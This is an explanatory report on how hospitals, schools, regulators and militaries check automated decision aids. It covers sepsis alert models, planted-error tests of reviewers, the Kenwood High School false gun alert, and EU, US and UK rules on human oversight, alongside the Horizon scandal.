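Between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared a week three weeks before each health system's first case with a week three weeks after it:

| | Before | After |
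|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and a larger share of them could be expected to trigger alerts. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43 percent, even though there were a third fewer patients. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were right. They may have been accurate warnings about very sick people, or the model may have been mistaking a viral disease for the bacterial infections that sepsis procedures usually assume.

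Treating "alert" and "no alert" as two categories gives this shift a population stability index of about 0.10, which is on the border between little and moderate change by the usual cut-offs. The nurses' complaints indicated the burden better than the index would have.

#### Inputs that reflected the doctors' suspicions

The first version of the sepsis model included antibiotic prescriptions among its inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood tests and antibiotics, the model's score can rise and trigger an alert about a patient the doctor is already treating. Such an alert is poor confirmation of the doctor's suspicion because it partly results from that suspicion.

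Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They counted different sets of predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
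| Only before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing, so it could not help find patients whom doctors had not already begun to investigate or treat. The last two rows differ so much because in 85 percent of the sepsis cases, doctors had acted before the patient met the formal criteria.

Early prediction is also harder because the record contains less data. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a basic model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger drop suggests that it relied on doctors' behaviour, but the lack of data probably explains a good part of the decline.

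#### What version 2 changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The table gives the range of results across the four systems, with the alert threshold set so that each version caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

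| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version performed better at every site. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. This largely answers the criticism that the model's predictions merely followed doctors' decisions, although *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication among the new version's inputs too.

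The threshold score that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of cases there instead of 60 percent.

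The study did not test whether the model saves lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

### Judging an aid after people act on it

When doctors respond to an aid's alerts, they change the outcomes they would use to judge it. This happens with any prediction that influences its own result. With sepsis, the errors can go in both directions.

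In an invented example, an aid flags 100 patients, 30 of whom are on course for sepsis. Prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 10 of those 30, so 10 correct alerts look like false alarms. Doctors also order cultures and antibiotics for 10 flagged patients whose organs are failing for some other reason. The definition that Wong's team used in 2026 counts organ failure together with a culture and antibiotics as sepsis, so 10 false alarms look correct. The record still shows 30 cases among 100 alerts, the same as if nobody had acted.

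Wong's team acknowledged that alerts might have inflated the model's accuracy in this way. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because effects in opposite directions can cancel each other out.

The most direct remedy is to hide a random sample of alerts and track those patients' outcomes. A hospital with 400 alerts a month that hid one in twenty would have 240 hidden cases after a year. If 48 of these patients developed sepsis, the estimated sepsis rate without a displayed alert would be 20 percent, give or take about 5 points. Comparing their outcomes with those of patients whose alerts were displayed would also show whether the alerts helped.

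If the alert is known to work, there is a serious objection to withholding it from 48 people, since it might have saved them. If nobody knows whether it works, showing it to everyone is also risky. The kidney-alert trial hid the alerts for about half of its patients and found no overall benefit from showing them.

**Modelling treatment.** Statisticians can instead try to estimate what would have happened without the alert, using records of who received treatment and why. This fails if doctors treat everybody with a high score, and it would have failed for the pneumonia patients with asthma. A cruder approach is to drop the cases in which an alert could have influenced care, which Kamran and colleagues say the 2021 validation did. This removes the distortion but also excludes many of the patients with the highest risk scores.

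A hospital can run a model silently, with its scores hidden from staff. Before launch, this tests the model fairly because it cannot influence treatment. Silent running is also a good way to test a replacement, though the test is not perfectly fair. In the 2026 study, version 1 ran silently while version 2 sent the alerts, so only version 2 could affect the outcomes used to judge both. The researchers would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

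### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A hospital also needs to know whether its reviewers are catching mistakes. Ordinary records can't show this, because errors that reviewers miss usually go unrecorded. If the hospital plants errors itself, it knows how many there were and can work out what share the reviewers caught.

Airports test baggage screeners as they work. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. It then reveals that the object was not real, so that nobody searches the bag for it.

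A dosing aid could do something similar by occasionally displaying a dose calculated from a false patient weight. If the doctor approved it, the software would block the order and display the correct dose. The block must never fail, because the false dose could poison a patient.

A hospital needs a fair number of planted errors to estimate how often a doctor catches them. A doctor who catches 8 out of 10 might have a true catch rate between 44 and 97 percent. For one who catches 20 out of 50, the plausible range is about 26 to 55 percent, which is narrow enough to show that the doctor does not reliably catch errors. Planting 50 errors at one a day would take 50 working days. The hospital could get an answer sooner by pooling results across a whole ward, and staff might resent that less than individual scores.

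The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A weight of 700 kg tests very little because it is obviously wrong. An invented patient is a poor test because the doctor can't go to the bedside and see that the patient is thin. Planting errors makes errors more common, and the spacecraft experiments suggest that people check more carefully after finding one, so the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be without the tests. The extra checking is partly a benefit to the hospital, as long as the tests continue.

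Planted cases can also test the software. Wright's demonstration was an accidental test of this kind, and a hospital could run one automatically every night. The test patients would need newly created records, because a record created before November 2009 would presumably have kept amiodarone's old code and kept passing the test while real patients missed their reminders.

### How many hospitals monitor

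*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) is a US government analysis of a 2024 survey of American hospitals. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 79 percent had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them. Fifty-eight percent had done so for all or most of their models, and 18 percent of respondents did not know.

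These figures probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. About half of those invited replied, and hospitals that monitor may have been more likely to reply. A single check in the month after launch would also count as "evaluation or monitoring", even though the amiodarone reminder would have passed such a check at any time before the code changed. The survey did not ask whether anyone counted alerts, hid a sample of them or planted errors.

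Monitoring may have become more common since then. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI that includes monitoring safety performance, according to HIT Consultant. There seems to be no comparable survey of government agencies, whose benefit and child-welfare tools can also fail unnoticed.

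## Procedures and laws that assign the checking

The missing amiodarone reminders in Boston went unnoticed for three years, apparently because nobody had the job of updating the rule when the drug's code changed. Monitoring software could have counted the reminders, but somebody would still have had to read the count and fix the rule. Organisations can assign that work in several ways:

- Each data source has a named owner, who must investigate reported errors and can correct the record.
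- Each record has an expiry date, after which nobody may use it until someone has renewed it.
- A second person checks the facts from a separate source.
- Somebody has the authority to stop the action.
- The person affected can see the data and appeal.

An owner should be one person with a deputy, because each member of a committee can assume that a colleague is handling the problem. The analyst who noticed changes at the school in Minab in 2019 had no such person to tell.

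Renewing entries when they expire takes labour. Suppose a military database lists 100,000 buildings, 1 percent of which change their use each year (invented figures). If entries expire after two years and the renewals are evenly spread, the average entry is a year old, so about 1,000 entries are wrong at any time. Renewing 50,000 entries a year at ten minutes each takes about 8,300 hours, the work of five people. A one-year limit would halve the errors and double the work. Whoever renews an entry also has to look at new evidence rather than reread the old label.

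Appeals bring in facts missing from the data, such as the payslips that people who received Robodebt notices could have produced. But they come after the decision and are a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong. Suppose an agency sends 20,000 debt notices, 1,000 of them wrong. If 100 of those 1,000 recipients appeal and 90 win, the agency will record an error rate of 0.45 percent, although the true rate is 5 percent.

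### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, a camera system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student with a bag of crisps for someone with a gun. The system, Omnilert, scans video for weapons and sends an alert to trained safety staff, who either validate it and call the police or cancel it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

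| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

The human review worked and took about two minutes, but armed police still arrived seventeen minutes later. According to the students' lawsuit, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched four boys who were waiting for a ride home after football practice.

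The state's Inspector General for Education investigated how the cancellation was missed. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, 10 of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in a separate text, which someone zooming in on a phone could easily miss. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

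The school system says that it sends alerts to principals only "for awareness purposes", but a principal who sees what seems to be a student with a gun will find it hard not to act. The procedure assigned the check to the safety office but left everyone else able to act on the unchecked alert. The principal could see the image and had more than ten minutes to consider it, but did not see that the reviewers had already rejected it. The officers who drew their guns knew even less, because they had only a report of an armed person.

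The designers could have put the word "cancelled" over the image, so that anyone who opened the alert would see it. They could also have sent alerts to the reviewers first and to everyone else only after validation. Waiting for validation would delay the wider alert by a minute or two in a real shooting, when minutes matter. But the Banner reports that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent had required a call to the police. At that rate, sending 1,000 alerts to 15 people each would produce 15,000 messages, and fewer than 10 of the alerts would require a call to the police.

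A cancellation also has to reach everyone who has passed on the alert. The safety office could cancel the alert in Omnilert, but it could not recall the officers because it did not know they were coming. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* cites the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control of notifications once the police are involved. A rule that the precinct must phone the safety office before sending a car to an Omnilert alert would probably have prevented the incident.

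The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations. Training looks like the weakest of the three, partly because investigators received no attendance records and could not confirm that the original sessions had taken place. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the lawsuit's claim that the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The timeline suggests that the schools did have a protocol, but that it failed as soon as one person did not follow it.

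### European and American rules

Some laws and official guidance now specify who must check a decision aid. They differ in whether that person can see the data and has time to question it.

| Rule | Who must act | Access to the data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | the maker designs for oversight, and the user appoints overseers | overseers must be able to interpret the output, but need not see every input | not mentioned |
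| US criteria for exempt medical software | the maker | the doctor must be able to review the basis of the recommendation | urgency counts against exemption |
| US bank guidance on models | independent experts | broad, apart from what a vendor withholds | urgency can justify using a model before validation |

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the checking between providers, which make AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement.

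*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since the warning in Kupfer and colleagues' recruitment experiment did not significantly improve people's choices.

Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, which keeps the checks independent. But lawmakers can waive the rule for police, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match can do great harm in those settings.

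*Article 26* of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of deployers, such as hospitals and banks. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. To the extent that they control the input data, they must ensure it is "relevant and sufficiently representative".

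Article 26's requirement that input data be "relevant" and "sufficiently representative" suits a set of data better than a single record. If a hospital still lists a patient at 70 kg after the patient has lost 20 kg, the outdated entry could satisfy Article 26, because weight is relevant to the dose and the hospital's weights as a whole may represent its patients well. European data-protection law partly fills this gap by requiring organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Article 26 leaves another gap because it covers only data under the deployer's control. A bank that buys a finished credit score may control none of the inputs, and its employees may never see them.

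The Act has no requirement about the time allowed for each case. A benefits office could appoint a trained officer with full authority to override the system and give them 400 cases in an eight-hour shift, or about 70 seconds each. One could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the office, or eventually a court, would have to decide.

*Article 72*, in the version of 27 July 2026, requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on performance after the sale, throughout each system's lifetime. Much of this data has to come from deployers, and a deployer can't report errors that its reviewers never noticed.

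Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the chapter that contains Articles 14 and 26. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but the monitoring it requires is meant to show whether systems comply with the postponed rules. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this monitoring.

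#### Medical software in the United States

American law uses an exemption to encourage software makers to let doctors check recommendations. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the maker intends the doctor to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and not rely primarily on it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the final guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

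According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. Another summary, in the National Law Review, adds that doctors should receive relevant patient information, including what is not known. For the dosing aid, a sensible reading is that the screen must show the weight of 70 kg and either its date or a note that nobody recorded one.

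According to a second National Law Review article, the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a doctor can really review the basis for a recommendation. Software for emergencies is therefore more likely to count as a device. This approach is better than the EU's, which doesn't address time, because it doesn't assume that a doctor with 30 seconds can do the same checking as one with 30 minutes.

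The test still depends on what the maker intends and what the screen allows doctors to review, not on whether they review it. Doctors in the Pakistani trial had both the evidence and the time to check the advice, and its errors still misled them. An aid that gives doctors everything they need to review its basis could qualify for the exemption even if they rarely do so. Makers could find out whether doctors check the advice by testing their software with planted errors before claiming the exemption.

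#### Bank models

On 17 April 2026, American regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on bank models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. An analyst who discovers that a loan model runs on old income figures, but can't delay its launch, has the expertise and independence but lacks the standing.

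Under the guidance, banks should also check the quality of a model's inputs, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and consider whether one bad data source could affect several models at once. They should validate the models they buy even when a vendor keeps its code, data or methods secret.

But the challengers examine models, not individual loans. The guidance assigns no particular role to a loan officer who sees one applicant's score, and none to the applicant.

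The guidance is also voluntary. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are changing so fast. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use these kinds of AI.

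The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules. A bank could therefore leave a calculation like Robodebt's, which divided a year's income by 26, out of its model reviews, even though a calculation's complexity is a poor guide to the harm it can do.

### British law on automated decisions and advice

In Britain, people have more specific rights when a computer decides alone than when it advises an official. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's main data-protection law, took effect on 5 February 2026. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that the provision covers significant decisions based on personal data and made solely by automated processing. The person affected can get information about the decision, make representations, have a human intervene, and contest the result.

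These safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if an AI system strongly influenced the result. If a council's software rejects applications for housing support on its own, applicants have all four rights. They lose those four rights if an official meaningfully reviews each rejection, even if the official nearly always agrees with the software. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" shouldn't count as meaningful involvement, but an applicant may find this hard to prove. Green's worry that human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable applies here.

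Huq looks for a remedy in a case about grammar schools. A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep the selective schools that the previous council had agreed to replace. There was little time to select pupils for the coming year, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary concluded that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him in 1976.

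Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

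Huq argues that this duty to inquire also covers officials who act on AI recommendations. When an official relies heavily on a system, the authority should check both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. For the council's housing software, this might mean asking whether anyone had tested it on local applicants and how often it had been wrong.

The main difficulty is how little the courts demand. A 2014 ruling on where to rebury King Richard III confirmed that the authority decides what to investigate. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is strict enough, because once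 an authority depends on a system, it needs information about the system's reliability to make a rational decision.

Huq's reading seems a natural extension of the case, but it is a legal argument, not a ruling. It usefully places the duty on the authority, which can demand test results from a vendor, rather than on a single official with a queue of cases, who cannot. Its weakness is that a court will enforce the duty only if somebody sues, and applicants may not know that software was involved in the decision.

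### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches across Britain. Sub-postmasters ran most of these branches. They were self-employed, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often demanded that the sub-postmaster pay it. It prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting, and some went to prison.

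In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

A rule of evidence had made these convictions easier to obtain. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, which critics considered impractical, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence otherwise.

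Either side can challenge the presumption that a computer was working correctly, but in effect it left the job of questioning the data to the accused sub-postmaster, who was least able to see them. A sub-postmaster could see only the branch's own screen and receipts, while Fujitsu held the error logs and knew about the bugs. To obtain the logs, a defendant had to explain why they might matter, which is hard to do without having seen them.

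The presumption also relies on the mistaken assumption that a computer system that is rarely wrong overall is rarely wrong in the cases that are prosecuted. Suppose that in one year, 40 of 10,000 branches have a false shortfall caused by a bug, 20 have a real one caused by theft, and the rest balance (invented figures). Horizon's accounts are then right in 99.6 percent of branches, but 40 of the 60 branches with a reported shortfall have done nothing wrong. Prosecutors choose defendants from those 60 branches, where computer errors are much more common than in branches overall.

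The presumption was still in place in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. Simply returning to the old rule would be a burden in cases that depend on routine evidence such as a text message. A better rule might require the party that controls a complex system to disclose its known faults, error logs and record of remote changes before relying on its output. The defence could then look for the bugs that mattered, and nobody would have to prove that the software had none, which is impossible for a large, complex system.

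### Time to question a target

Armed forces usually name the person responsible for an attack clearly, but it is less clear whether a commander has time to question the data. In its comments on Holland Michel's study, the ICRC insists that people must make the legal judgements about an attack and cannot transfer responsibility for them to a machine. It asks for time and a second source so that commanders can scrutinise an aid's output independently. Commanders must assess the information available from all sources, so the ICRC thinks relying on a single system's output is unlikely to satisfy the law.

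The ICRC also points out that slowing down can save civilians. In its guidance on preventing civilian casualties, the US Army recognises the value of "tactical patience", which means waiting and watching when the situation allows.

The military case for speed is serious. A mobile launcher may drive off within minutes of firing a missile, and if a check takes half an hour, the crew may get to fire again. Holland Michel cites estimates that decision aids could cut the time needed to find and analyse a target from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. Supporters add that software can search more sources than a person in the same time, which might reveal civilians whom a hurried officer would miss.

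How much checking officers do depends largely on how an army uses the time that software saves. If software cuts two hours of analysis to ten minutes, officers can spend the other 110 minutes looking for evidence that the target is wrong, or they can process eleven more targets. One team working around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each of the 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and thirty teams would have had about 43 minutes, not counting any work done before the war. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

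Software may also combine several steps of analysis into one recommendation. If it identifies the building, estimates the casualties and picks the weapon, the commander can approve or reject the plan but may not be able to tell which step went wrong. Extra time to review the plan helps little if the commander can't see the data behind each step.

The argument for speed is strongest for incoming missiles and moving targets, and much weaker for buildings. If a building has been in an army's database for ten years, the army can check it long before a war begins, give the entry an expiry date, and look again for signs of civilians shortly before a strike.
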